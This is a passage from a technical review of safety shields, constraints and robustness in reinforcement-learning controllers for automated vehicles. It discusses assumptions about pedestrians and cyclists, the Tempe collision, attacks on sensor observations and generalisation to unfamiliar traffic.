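Here u_RL is the proposed input and u is the corrected one. The corrected path must be consistent with a simplified model of the car's movement, avoid all reachable sets, and end in an invariably safe state.

They tested this on 2,352 motorway scenes recorded in Germany. The shielded policy never caused a collision or left the road during training, while the unshielded one did so almost constantly for the first third. The shielded policy also learned much faster. Motorways have no crossing traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often the same shield would let a car through an intersection.

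Two of the settings are also optimistic. The safe distance assumes the ego vehicle can brake at up to 11.5 metres per second squared, more than most cars manage even on dry asphalt. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake equally hard, the required gap is only the 9 metres covered during the 0.3-second reaction time. If the ego vehicle manages only 8 metres per second squared, it needs 26 metres. Assuming strong brakes is cautious for the car in front but risky for the ego vehicle. The check also took 0.47 seconds on average, longer than the 0.4 seconds between plans, although the paper promises real-time guarantees. The researchers expect faster code to solve this.

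### Control barrier functions

A **control barrier function** h measures how far the car is from danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. At each step, the shield picks the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(present state)

with λ between 0 and 1. If h is a spare distance of 10 metres and λ is 0.1, at least 9 metres must remain after the next step. The car can therefore approach danger, but only ever more slowly. The calculation is usually fast because it covers a single step.

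It is hard to find a function for which a permitted action always exists. If h measures only distance, the car may satisfy the condition at one step but be going too fast to satisfy it at the next. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tests this by adding various filters to 30 policies that were unsafe on their own. The researchers had trained the policies to drive simulated automated vehicles, and ran them with the filters at a roundabout and an intersection without retraining them. Only filters with a verified backup manoeuvre prevented all collisions. Filters that checked just one step ahead still let vehicles collide, mostly with the lane boundaries.

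Wang and Althoff found a similar weakness in a barrier method that one of them had developed for motorways. The method was designed to plan one step at a time. When they extended it to longer plans, the share of runs in which the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road grew with the length of the plan. With reachable sets, that share stayed at zero.

### How far each participant could get

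All these shields depend on assumptions about how other participants move, and the assumptions differ much more between types than the formulas do. Here is what the studies assume:

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | constant speed, with a growing margin | not included |
| Mokhtari and Wagner | not included | one predicted path, for 0.5 s |
| Bouton and colleagues | a rule-abiding driver, with random changes in acceleration | along a crossing, at up to 2 m/s |
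| Wang and colleagues | along their possible routes, up to a maximum acceleration and speed | up to 5.02 m/s, reached instantly |
| Krasowski and colleagues | within accessible lanes, up to 8 m/s² | not included |
| Wang and Althoff | within permitted lanes, up to 11.5 m/s², no reversing | not included |

At 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle from the beginning of this section stops in 0.5 + 10/6, or about 2.2 seconds. If a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, her reachable set over that time is a circle with a radius of 4.3 metres. If she is standing at the kerb, the circle spans an ordinary lane.

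An oncoming car at the same speed has a larger set. If it can accelerate or brake at 8 metres per second squared and its speed can't exceed 60 km/h, it travels between 6 and 33 metres in 2.2 seconds. But as long as it stays in its lane, its set is only as wide as the lane, and the ego vehicle can drive past in the next one. The main uncertainty about a car is when it will reach the intersection, but for a pedestrian it is also uncertain whether she will enter the ego vehicle's path.

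The pedestrian's assumed top speed and the ego vehicle's speed both have a large effect. The table uses the same reaction time and braking rate as before.

| Speed of ego vehicle | Stopping distance | Stopping time | Pedestrian's reach at 2 m/s | Pedestrian's reach at 5.02 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 4.6 m | 1.3 s | 2.7 m | 6.7 m |
| 36 km/h | 13.3 m | 2.2 s | 4.3 m | 10.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | 2.8 s | 5.6 m | 14.1 m |

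A limit of 2 metres per second covers brisk walking but not running. Wang and colleagues set theirs at 5.02 metres per second, the 99th percentile of pedestrian speeds recorded at German intersections. The highest recorded speed was 15.07 metres per second, faster than any sprinter, and they reasonably treat it as an error. But 1% of the recorded speeds were above their limit, and some of those were presumably real people running.

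They give cyclists no rules of their own. A cyclist in a traffic lane counts as a vehicle with different limits, for example on braking, and a cyclist on the pavement counts as a pedestrian. Treating cyclists as pedestrians is risky because the assumed top speed for a pedestrian, 5.02 metres per second (18 km/h), is slightly below an ordinary cycling speed. Somebody who rides off the pavement onto a crossing at 20 km/h exceeds it. The car also has to recognise the type of participant correctly to apply the right limits ("When a participant's type is wrong, uncertain or hidden").

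The industry standard IEEE 2846 deals with such assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes them as upper limits on other road users' speed and acceleration, both along the road and sideways. Behaviour within the limits counts as "reasonably foreseeable". This form does not specify their values, so a developer has to derive them from recorded traffic and decide how many unusual cases to include.

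Reachable sets for pedestrians can also take traffic rules into account. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a review, lists a 2018 method by Koschi and colleagues that does this. If the program assumes that people on the pavement cross only where they are allowed to, most of their reachable sets no longer block the road. But pedestrians often cross elsewhere, and the assumption then fails.

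### What the guarantee covers

A shield based on reachable sets or responsibility-sensitive safety guarantees at most that **the ego vehicle won't cause a collision while the assumptions hold**, so collisions can still happen. Wang and Althoff call this guarantee legal safety because it assumes that other participants obey traffic law. Model checking gives a probability instead, but that too is only as reliable as the model of how people move.

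When Wang and Althoff let the shielded car choose its actions at random, it caused no collisions, but 11.5% of the runs ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. The other vehicles followed recorded paths and couldn't brake for the car, so real traffic would presumably cause fewer collisions. Krasowski and colleagues likewise leave collisions such as being hit from behind out of their rates, and don't report how many there were.

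For the guarantee to hold, several conditions have to be met:

- The car detects every relevant participant and measures positions and speeds within the assumed error.
- Nobody exceeds the assumed limits on speed, acceleration or direction.
- The ego vehicle brakes and steers at least as well as its model, on wet roads too.
- The program finishes each check before the car needs the result.
- The car is in a safe state when the shield takes over.

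The second condition is the one most likely to fail for pedestrians, and new traffic can also break the others ("Whether the constraints hold outside the training conditions"). When the second condition fails, the shield can still brake. Wang and Althoff's method loosens its assumptions about a vehicle as soon as it detects a violation, and switches to an emergency manoeuvre if no safe path remains. This may prevent the collision or reduce its severity, but the proof no longer applies.

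Fault is also a poor measure of protection for vulnerable road users. If a child runs into the road faster than the assumed limit and the car hits her, the car hasn't broken the guarantee. A developer could make the guarantee easier to meet by assuming a lower top speed for pedestrians, but this would make pedestrians less safe. Calling a controller provably safe therefore means little without the list of assumed limits.

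### Crowds

The main objection to hard limits is that they can leave the car with no permitted action except standing still. Bouton and colleagues therefore accept a small probability of collision, arguing that every action may break a hard constraint when uncertainty is very high.

A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the ego vehicle must be able to stop before any pedestrian could reach its path. With a clearance c to the nearest person and a top walking speed u, its speed can be at most

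v = b × (c/u − t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a pedestrian speed u of 2 metres per second, a car with 2 metres of clearance can travel at no more than 3 metres per second (11 km/h). At 1 metre, the car can't move, because the pedestrian could reach its path by the time the car began to brake. If pedestrians can run at 5.02 metres per second, the car can't move when anybody is within 2.5 metres, which is nearly always the case on a busy shopping street.

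The shield can compare the car's and pedestrian's positions at each moment instead of requiring the car to stop first. At 10 metres per second, the car's front reaches a point 8 metres ahead in 0.8 seconds, even if it starts braking after half a second. A pedestrian standing 3 metres to the side of that point can cover only 1.7 metres by then, so she can't get in front of the car. She could still walk into its side before it stops, and whether the shield should prevent that depends on who is considered to have caused the collision.

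Wang and colleagues allow the car to creep forward at about 1 metre per second when a blocked view would otherwise leave it stuck. From that speed it stops within about 60 centimetres. They regard creeping as compatible with responsibility-sensitive safety, although strictly it drops both of their conditions for a crossing. The same manoeuvre could work in a crowd, where people would see the car coming slowly and could step aside, but a shield that allows for every possible movement has to include the possibility that they don't.

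A car can move more freely if its shield uses a likely prediction instead of the worst case. In Mokhtari and Wagner's crowded intersection, the car with the shield failed to finish its turn in time in 8 to 12% of episodes, about as often as the car without it, so a shield doesn't have to bring a car to a halt among pedestrians. But that shield doesn't protect against unlikely movements, and the car crossed at an average speed of only 11 to 12 km/h. Reachable sets offer a stronger guarantee because they cover those movements, but the experiments with them included no pedestrians, and even among cars alone the shielded vehicle in Aachen failed to reach its goal in about 70% of the scenes.

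## When a participant's type is wrong, uncertain or hidden

Type-specific distances, priorities and motion limits depend on the label that perception software gives each detected object. The software can mislabel an object, change its label from one moment to the next, or fail to detect it.

### What a wrong label changes

If the software labels a pedestrian at the kerb as a vehicle, the required distance between her centre and the ego vehicle's drops from 3.95 to 3.50 metres with Ren and colleagues' radii. The error changes her assumed motion much more. A shield that assumes a pedestrian can walk in any direction at 2 metres per second keeps the car out of the area within 4.3 metres of her while it stops from 36 km/h. If she is labelled as a vehicle and the shield assumes that vehicles stay in their lanes, it no longer allows for her stepping sideways.

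The opposite mistake can also be unsafe. If the software labels an oncoming motorcycle as a pedestrian, the shield may use a top speed of 5 metres per second for a motorcycle travelling at 14.

A wrong label can also cause harm after training if the learned policy takes each participant's type as an input, as that of Lian and colleagues does. If the simulator supplies the true types, the costs and priorities in training are correct. But on the road, the policy would respond to a pedestrian mislabelled as a vehicle the way it learned to respond to vehicles.

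How a participant's type is encoded also matters. Ren and colleagues code a vehicle as 0, a bicycle as 1 and a pedestrian as 2. If the software rates a vehicle and a pedestrian as equally likely and passes on the average, the policy receives the code for a bicycle. Giving the policy a separate probability for each type avoids this.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car used a conventional system, not a reinforcement-learning controller. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system labelled objects, predicted their paths and then planned the car's own path.

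The system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever a label changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it often couldn't tell that the object was moving. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

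| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
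| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and moving at 72 km/h. Within the system's limits on braking (7 metres per second squared) and jerk (5 metres per second cubed), it could have stopped in about 42 metres. By the time the system predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than those limits allowed. The system then withheld braking for a second, as it was designed to do to prevent false alarms, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

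The labels were only one cause. The safety driver was streaming a television show, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own assessment of a crash it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases.

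A learned policy could fail similarly if it relied on predicted paths that restarted whenever a participant's label changed. Lian and colleagues' state includes each participant's current relative velocity, so a label change alone wouldn't erase evidence of sideways movement. But the type code would still change abruptly, which could cause an abrupt change in the policy's braking.

### People who fit no class

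The woman in Tempe had the outline of a bicycle and moved like a pedestrian. Other people combine the features of several types in different ways:

- An e-scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel as fast as a cyclist, which is faster than Wang and colleagues assume for pedestrians.
- A wheelchair user moves at about walking pace but takes up more room and can't jump back. A wheelchair 1.2 metres long extends 0.6 metres from its centre, so Ren and colleagues' pedestrian circle leaves 1.6 metres in front of it, compared with 1.96 metres for somebody standing.
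- A child is a pedestrian, but parked cars hide children more easily, and a child may run without warning.

Adding more classes helps only if the software recognises them. Setting each limit from a measured property, where possible, is more robust, because the car can measure an object's size and present speed however the software classifies it. The car can't measure how fast a standing person might start to run, so that limit still has to come from an assumption.

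The category for unknown objects needs particular care. In Tempe, the system predicted that an object labeled "other" would not move, which is the least cautious prediction for an object it could not identify.

### Participants hidden behind vehicles

A participant hidden behind a parked van has no type label. In the state representation used by Lian and colleagues, the flag that marks a participant as visible is then zero, so the policy receives the same input as for an empty pavement. A car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 8 metres only from 26 km/h or less, so if a pedestrian could emerge at that distance, the car has to slow down before the pedestrian can be detected.

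In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) trained policies for this situation at a zebra crossing in CARLA. Each policy controls only throttle and brake, using a greyscale camera image. The reinforcement learning is offline, meaning that each policy learns from about 22,000 recorded moments of driving instead of by trial and error.

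The reward depends on three warning signs: a pedestrian on the road, a crossing partly hidden by vehicles, and a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has disappeared. If the combined risk is high enough, the program replaces the reward for speed with a penalty for driving fast near pedestrians. As the paper describes it, the third sign lasts only one time step, although a pedestrian may stay hidden behind a van for several seconds.

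The researchers tested each policy in 100 episodes per setting. The table shows the results with 50 pedestrians, 30% of whom crossed unexpectedly. The vehicle beside the crossing was either a small one that hid part of the view or a large van.

| Learning algorithm | Partly hidden: success, collision, timeout | Fully hidden: success, collision, timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 98%, 2%, 0% | 91%, 3%, 6% |
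| Conservative Q-learning | 87%, 1%, 12% | 42%, 0%, 58% |
| Behavioural proximal policy optimisation | 90%, 10%, 0% | 91%, 9%, 0% |

All three policies learned from the same rewards, yet one mostly waited until time ran out and another hit someone in about 9% of episodes. The reward alone doesn't determine how a policy handles a hidden crossing. Conservative Q-learning lowers the predicted value of actions that are missing from the recordings, which may explain its long waits. The difference between 3% and 0% collisions is too small to mean much with only 100 episodes per policy.

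The simulated pedestrians limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The researchers describe 40% of them as running, but their speed is 6 km/h, a brisk walk. On the other hand, CARLA's default walkers may cause collisions that real people would avoid. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports fewer collisions when the pedestrians are controlled by a model trained to perceive and move more like a person, under otherwise identical conditions.

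Labelling errors can also corrupt the reward. Asodia and colleagues used a program to apply their warning signs to 1,315 real camera images. A human annotator had marked 318 of them as unsafe, and the program flagged only 28.9% of those. It detected one pedestrian behind a road sign whom the annotator had missed. But it rated a scene with a clearly visible pedestrian on the road as safe, perhaps because she was standing on road markings, which the software classifies separately from the road. A policy trained on that image would be rewarded for speed. Because only one person annotated the images, the experiment can't establish how often the program was wrong, as the researchers acknowledge.

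The group's 2026 follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, replaces the on-off switch with weights that vary with the program's confidence in its reading of the scene. It reports better safety in CARLA at several levels of occlusion.

Another approach is to assume that any hidden space large enough to hold a participant may contain one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) does this with a planner that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The planner tracks where a hidden participant could be and narrows this down as the car sees more of the scene. It also plans separately for the different things the car may see next, so the car can keep moving while a safe response remains available. The researchers report guaranteed collision avoidance but demonstrate it in only one simulated scenario.

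The planner still has to account for the types of participant that could be in a hidden area. The gap behind a parked van can hide a child but not a car, while a turning truck can hide a cyclist riding beside it. The area hidden by the truck also moves, so a space that was visibly empty a second ago may now be occupied.

### Noise and attacks on the observations

Even when the types are right, the measured positions and speeds contain errors. A policy that meets its cost limit with accurate measurements may not meet it with altered ones. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with deliberate attacks during an unprotected left turn in SUMO. The only other participants were vehicles, and the observation contained no type labels.

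The attacker is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for collisions. At each step it picks a harmful acceleration. A program then changes each number in the ego vehicle's observation by at most a small fixed amount, so that the driving policy's output moves towards that acceleration. If an input of 1 stood for 100 metres, a change of 0.05 would shift another car's observed position by 5 metres.

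The table shows how often the ego vehicle completed the turn without a collision, over 200 test episodes.

| Controller | No attack | Up to 0.01 | Up to 0.03 | Up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| The same, with a Lagrange multiplier | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Fan and colleagues' controller | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

The paper's claim that constrained methods resist attack better than ordinary ones holds against proximal policy optimisation, which succeeded in only 41.3% of episodes under the weakest attack. But adding a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic didn't make it more resistant at any attack strength. At a strength of 0.03 the multiplier may have made it less resistant, though the results without the multiplier varied too widely to be sure.

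Fan and colleagues train their own controller against the attacker under two constraints. The first limits the collision risk of the controller's actions when its observations are accurate. The second requires those actions to stay similar when the attacker alters the observations. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses a constraint like the second but allows the attacker only a limited number of alterations, because disturbances in real traffic are infrequent.

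Oddly, Fan and colleagues' controller did better against the strongest attack (0.05) than against the middle one (0.03). Any alteration allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so a perfect attacker would do at least as much damage to the same policy at 0.05 as at 0.03. Unless the researchers trained a separate policy for each strength, the attacker must have missed some effective alterations, and the true worst case is worse than the table shows.

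Ordinary sensor noise is less dangerous because it doesn't push the policy consistently towards a collision, and a shield can allow for it. *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* (Kamran, 2024) combines a learned policy with a check based on worst-case assumptions. Kamran reports that, in simulations at intersections with hidden vehicles, the combination stayed safe with more sensor noise than in training. It needed up to 83% fewer safety interventions than a rule-based policy.

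A consistency constraint would be harder to apply to type labels. If the policy had to act almost identically whether an object was labelled a vehicle or a pedestrian, it could no longer treat the two differently.

### Choosing a constraint when the type is uncertain

If the classifier gives several types a realistic probability, the controller can apply the strictest of their constraints or average the constraints by probability.

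Suppose an object stands 3 metres to the side of the ego vehicle's path. If it is a parked vehicle, the ego vehicle may pass at 50 km/h. If it is a pedestrian who could step out at 2 metres per second, she could reach the path in 1.5 seconds. With the reaction time and braking used above, the ego vehicle can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 22 km/h or less.

The table shows what happens if the object is a pedestrian who steps out at the worst moment. The injury risks come from Monfort and Mueller's curve.

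| Method | Probability given to "pedestrian" | Permitted speed | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | any realistic value | 22 km/h | none | none |
| Average | 50% | 36 km/h | 14 km/h | 4% |
| Average | 20% | 44 km/h | 23 km/h | 9% |
| Average | 5% | 49 km/h | 27 km/h | 13% |

Averaging the speeds for each possible type protects a pedestrian least when the classifier is most confident that the pedestrian is something else. The averaged speed is also too fast for a pedestrian and needlessly slow for a parked vehicle.

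Averaging expected harm is easier to justify than averaging speeds or distances. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, minimising average harm reduces total injuries over many encounters. But a limit on average harm still leaves some people with much less protection. If an object has a 20% chance of being a pedestrian and a collision would harm nobody otherwise, the risk to an actual pedestrian can be five times the limit. Wheelchair users would regularly face this extra risk if the software recognised them less reliably than other pedestrians.

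A policy trained with realistic labelling errors and a limit on expected cost will also tend to average, because the limit applies to the average cost. Such training is still useful because the policy learns how much to rely on the labels. But the strictest constraint has to come from outside this training, most naturally from a shield.

Applying the strictest constraint may slow the ego vehicle to 22 km/h for many bins and parked motorcycles if the controller treats a type with a 1% probability as plausible. Also, no single type is strictest in every respect, because pedestrians turn faster but cyclists cover more ground. The shield therefore has to combine the places that each plausible type could reach.

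The list of plausible types also has to include the right one. In Tempe, the software labelled the pedestrian "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so applying the strictest constraint among those types would still have left out the one for pedestrians. A safer rule would keep "pedestrian" on the list for every object of roughly human size until the software has strong evidence against it.

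## Whether the constraints hold outside the training conditions

A policy learns from one mix of situations and then has to drive in another. Whether the designer used a penalty or a cost limit, the policy is a fixed network after training, so no multiplier rises if collisions become more frequent.

A learned limit can fail even when the policy meets nothing new. Suppose a policy collides in 0.1% of ordinary crossings and in 20% of those where a pedestrian steps out against the lights. If such pedestrians appear in 1% of training episodes, the average collision rate is

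0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

and the policy meets a limit of 0.3%. In a district where they appear in 10% of crossings, the same policy has a rate of

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

which is seven times the limit. In practice the 20% may rise too, because a network often responds badly to situations unlike those it trained on. Researchers call such situations **out of distribution**.

### Six kinds of change

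| Change | How a penalty can fail | How a learned cost limit can fail | How a shield can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser traffic | Waiting takes longer, so a risky gap is worth more points | Difficult crossings make up more of the average | Other road users could be almost anywhere in the junction, so the car stays put |
| More aggressive drivers | The policy expects drivers to yield as they did in training | The cost critic learned from gentler drivers and underestimated the danger | Drivers exceed the assumed speed or don't give way |
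| Pedestrians who break rules | The policy seldom lost points for hitting one | They were too rare in training to affect the average | They run faster than the shield allows for, or cross where it assumes nobody will |
| New junction layout | The policy misjudges whose path crosses its own | The average covered only the old layouts | The map lacks a lane or a crossing |
| Another simulator | The policy relies on quirks of the old one, such as cars that always brake in time | The new simulator's traffic produces costs at a different rate | The car brakes more weakly than its model |
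| Real roads | All of the above can happen at once, with sensor errors | The same, and the training average says nothing about real traffic | The car detects somebody late or not at all, or the road is wet |

A shield's check doesn't depend on how often a situation came up in training, so a rare situation is as safe as a common one if the shield's assumptions hold in both. These assumptions differ between shields. If a shield's guarantee depends on nobody exceeding 60 km/h, it no longer holds when a driver approaches at a steady 70 km/h. A shield that projects the measured speed forward handles this driver, but not one who accelerates to close a gap.

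### Keeping the limit and retraining the policy

A cost limit has the clearest advantage over a penalty when the designer can retrain the policy. If drivers in the new conditions seldom let the ego vehicle in, retraining with the old penalty produces a riskier policy. With a cost limit, retraining adjusts the Lagrange multiplier until the average cost is back at the limit, provided that some policy can meet it.

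*A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics* (Kamran, Simão and colleagues, 2022) examined merging traffic, varying how likely other drivers were to cooperate and how they cooperated. A reward engineered for one kind of traffic did not necessarily produce the best behaviour when the traffic changed on the same road. Constrained methods with a simple reward and cost kept the car safe and efficient without retuning the reward. As stated, this result is about the designer's settings. A much stronger result would be that a policy trained among cooperative drivers stayed safe, without further training, among drivers who never yield.

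Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, went a step further and learned the constraints themselves from examples of safe driving. Their method, first released in 2023, describes each example policy π by its average discounted totals of certain features, such as speed, position and crashes. It then permits any new policy whose totals are a weighted average of the examples' totals:

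f(π) = w₁f(π₁) + … + w_k f(π_k)

Here f(π) is the list of totals, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose one example policy spends 4 seconds per trip close to other cars and never speeds, while another is never close to other cars but speeds for 2 seconds. A policy that spends 2 seconds close to other cars and speeds for 1 second is halfway between them. If the unknown limits apply to weighted sums of the features, any limit that allows both examples also allows the policy in between. The method therefore never permits a policy that breaks the unknown limits, as long as the examples are safe and the totals are exact.

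Lindner and colleagues inferred constraints at a simulated four-way intersection with very defensive drivers, then tested those constraints with very aggressive ones. The policies trained under the constraints had few violations, but an idealised imitation method, which reused the best of the example policies, became unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

This comparison shows that a definition of safety can carry over even when driving behaviour does not. But Lindner and colleagues optimised a new policy among the aggressive drivers, so they did not test how an existing policy copes with them. When the program found no policy that met the constraints, a default controller kept the car still before the intersection, which also counts as safe. Each setting had five training runs. The violations include speeding and driving too close as well as crashes. The test traffic consisted only of other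 drivers, so the results give no evidence about pedestrians or cyclists.

The same paper contains evidence against reusing a penalty with a different reward. The researchers inferred a penalty from examples of left and right turns, then added it to a reward for going straight. Violations became substantially more frequent, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size relative to the new reward. The resulting policies usually still avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

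### Training for unfamiliar drivers

In his 2024 thesis, Kamran concludes that training policies with several noise levels and human behaviours isn't enough to make them robust to new driving styles. He treats each driver's intention as a hidden quantity and separates predicting it from deciding what to do. During training, he also falsifies the intention when a conflict is near, so the policy learns to cope with wrong predictions.

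Kamran reports that this approach transferred to new driving styles in simulated merging. A related policy, trained on recordings of human drivers merging in real motorway traffic, succeeded in every test when he combined it with a run-time safety check. However, the policy did not drive a real car, and motorway merging involves no pedestrians or cyclists.

### An unchanged policy in denser traffic

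Researchers have to leave a policy unchanged and alter the traffic to test it outside its training conditions. Li and colleagues did this at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Their standard test has about 20 vehicles per kilometre and a random mix of destinations. The harder test has about 30, and every episode is a left turn. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision or another serious violation.

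| Controller | Standard test | Dense left turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 21.1% | 35.3% | 1.7 |
| Single Lagrange multiplier | 12.4% | 23.1% | 1.9 |
| State-dependent multiplier | 13.6% | 22.3% | 1.6 |
| Action correction with a cost critic | 11.5% | 16.5% | 1.4 |
| Li and colleagues' controller with an adaptive filter | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.8 |
| Fixed filter | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.7 |

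Constraints lowered the violation rate in both tests, but the rate still rose in the harder one. With a single Lagrange multiplier, it rose by about the same factor as without any constraint. If the limit had been 12.4%, the policy's rate in the harder test would have been almost twice the limit. Only the fixed filter kept the violation rate down, but with it the car ran out of time in 88% of the dense episodes.

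The experiment can't show how much of the increase comes from unfamiliar traffic, because left turns cross more paths than right turns and would probably cause more violations at any density. Running only left turns at both densities would separate the two effects. The results also varied widely between the three training runs, especially without a constraint, so small differences between the ratios mean little.

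The test by Abouelazm and colleagues in "Penalties in the reward" showed a similar pattern at three intersections that the controllers hadn't seen in training. The risk term made the car safer at every traffic density, but it didn't make the collision rate less sensitive to density. From half to full density, the rate rose by a factor of 1.8 without the risk term and 2.0 with it.

The adaptive filter in the table tightens its safety margin when the predictions of the controller's five critics differ or span a wide range of outcomes. In one simulation, three crashed cars blocked the junction. The uncertainty rose sharply, the filter intervened more strongly, and the ego vehicle drove slowly around the wrecks.

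The critics may agree and still be wrong, which is dangerous because the filter relaxes its margin whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile, as it nearly always is in ordinary traffic. If all five critics learned that cyclists stop at red lights, they might confidently predict a safe outcome when a cyclist runs one, and the filter would be at its most permissive. Li and colleagues tested only with vehicles, so their results don't show whether this happens with cyclists or pedestrians.

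### Benchmarks with unseen towns

The first CARLA benchmark, published with the simulator in 2017, tested driving controllers in a town and weather they had not trained in. The reinforcement-learning controller did badly even in the training town, so its results are weak evidence about current methods. MetaDrive, a 2021 simulator that Li and Okhrin later used, assembles road layouts from building blocks. Its developers found that policies trained on more layouts did better on new ones.

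Testing a policy at a second intersection is a more modest version of the same test. Mokhtari and Wagner's policy performed about the same there, with or without its run-time check, but the simulated pedestrians followed the same program at both intersections.

Newer benchmarks use recordings of real traffic, such as those in nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which include real road layouts, pedestrians and cyclists. A simulator replays a scene, replaces one vehicle with the controller under test, and usually lets a simple program adjust the speed of the other vehicles. The roads and starting situations are realistic, but the reactions of other road users are less so.

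### Self-play policies on other benchmarks

The strongest results without retraining come from **self-play**, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in the simulation and learn from each other. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, roughly 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

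Each copy controls a car, a truck, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and receives a description of how its own body or vehicle moves. Its reward combines terms for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, and obeying lights and stop signs. The program randomly varies the weights of these terms between copies, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few even drive against the traffic. No copy can observe another's weights or destination, so a policy must cope with many driving styles without knowing which one it is facing.

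This approach varies the training conditions so widely that fewer situations fall outside them, rather than relying on a constraint that holds in unfamiliar conditions. The policy has penalties but no cost limit or shield. Because it receives its reward weights as an input, a designer can also make it more cautious after training by changing them.

One policy, trained on variants of eight synthetic maps, scored higher than the best specialised controllers on three outside benchmarks without retraining. The benchmarks were CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator for the Waymo recordings. They differed from the training conditions in road layout, simulator, other drivers' behaviour and sensor errors, all at the same time.

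| | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,118 | 44,097 |
| Collisions | 15 (1.3%) | 187 (0.42%) |
| Started in a collision, or impossible because of sensor noise | 9 | about 78 |
| Caused by other road users, according to the researchers | 6 | about 104 |
| Avoidable and the policy's fault, according to the researchers | 0 | 5 (0.01%) |

The policy's collision rate in Waymax is 0.42% counting all collisions and 0.01% counting only those that were the policy's fault. The researchers judged fault themselves, but they published videos of every reported infraction so that others can check.

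Their results for pedestrians and cyclists are harder to interpret. Of the six genuine collisions in nuPlan, four involved pedestrians who walked into the vehicle while it was stopped or taking evasive action. These pedestrians didn't react to the car, whereas most real people would have stopped. In CARLA, a fifth of all infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and ignored the car's evasive manoeuvre. The researchers consider these infractions a limitation of the benchmark, because preventing them would require drastic overfitting to that scenario.

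That is reasonable if the policy would have to memorise where CARLA's pedestrians appear. But real children also run into the road without looking, and a car can prepare by slowing down near places where one might emerge. The main analysis sorts collisions by cause but doesn't give collision rates per encounter with a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, so it can't show whether the policy protects pedestrians and cyclists as well as it avoids cars.

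The paper reports an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, presumably in Gigaflow's own traffic, where the other road users are copies of the same policy. The figure can't come from the recorded Waymax scenes, because each covers less than 100 metres and all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 kilometres. In those scenes, the policy averaged at most about 24 kilometres between collisions, or about 880 if only the five avoidable ones count. However, the scenes are probably harder than an average stretch of road, and many of the collisions were unavoidable.

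In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way to Gigaflow, using the map of a real city. Their policies scored lower than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax. Some had learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play can therefore produce competent driving without correcting for gaps in the penalties.

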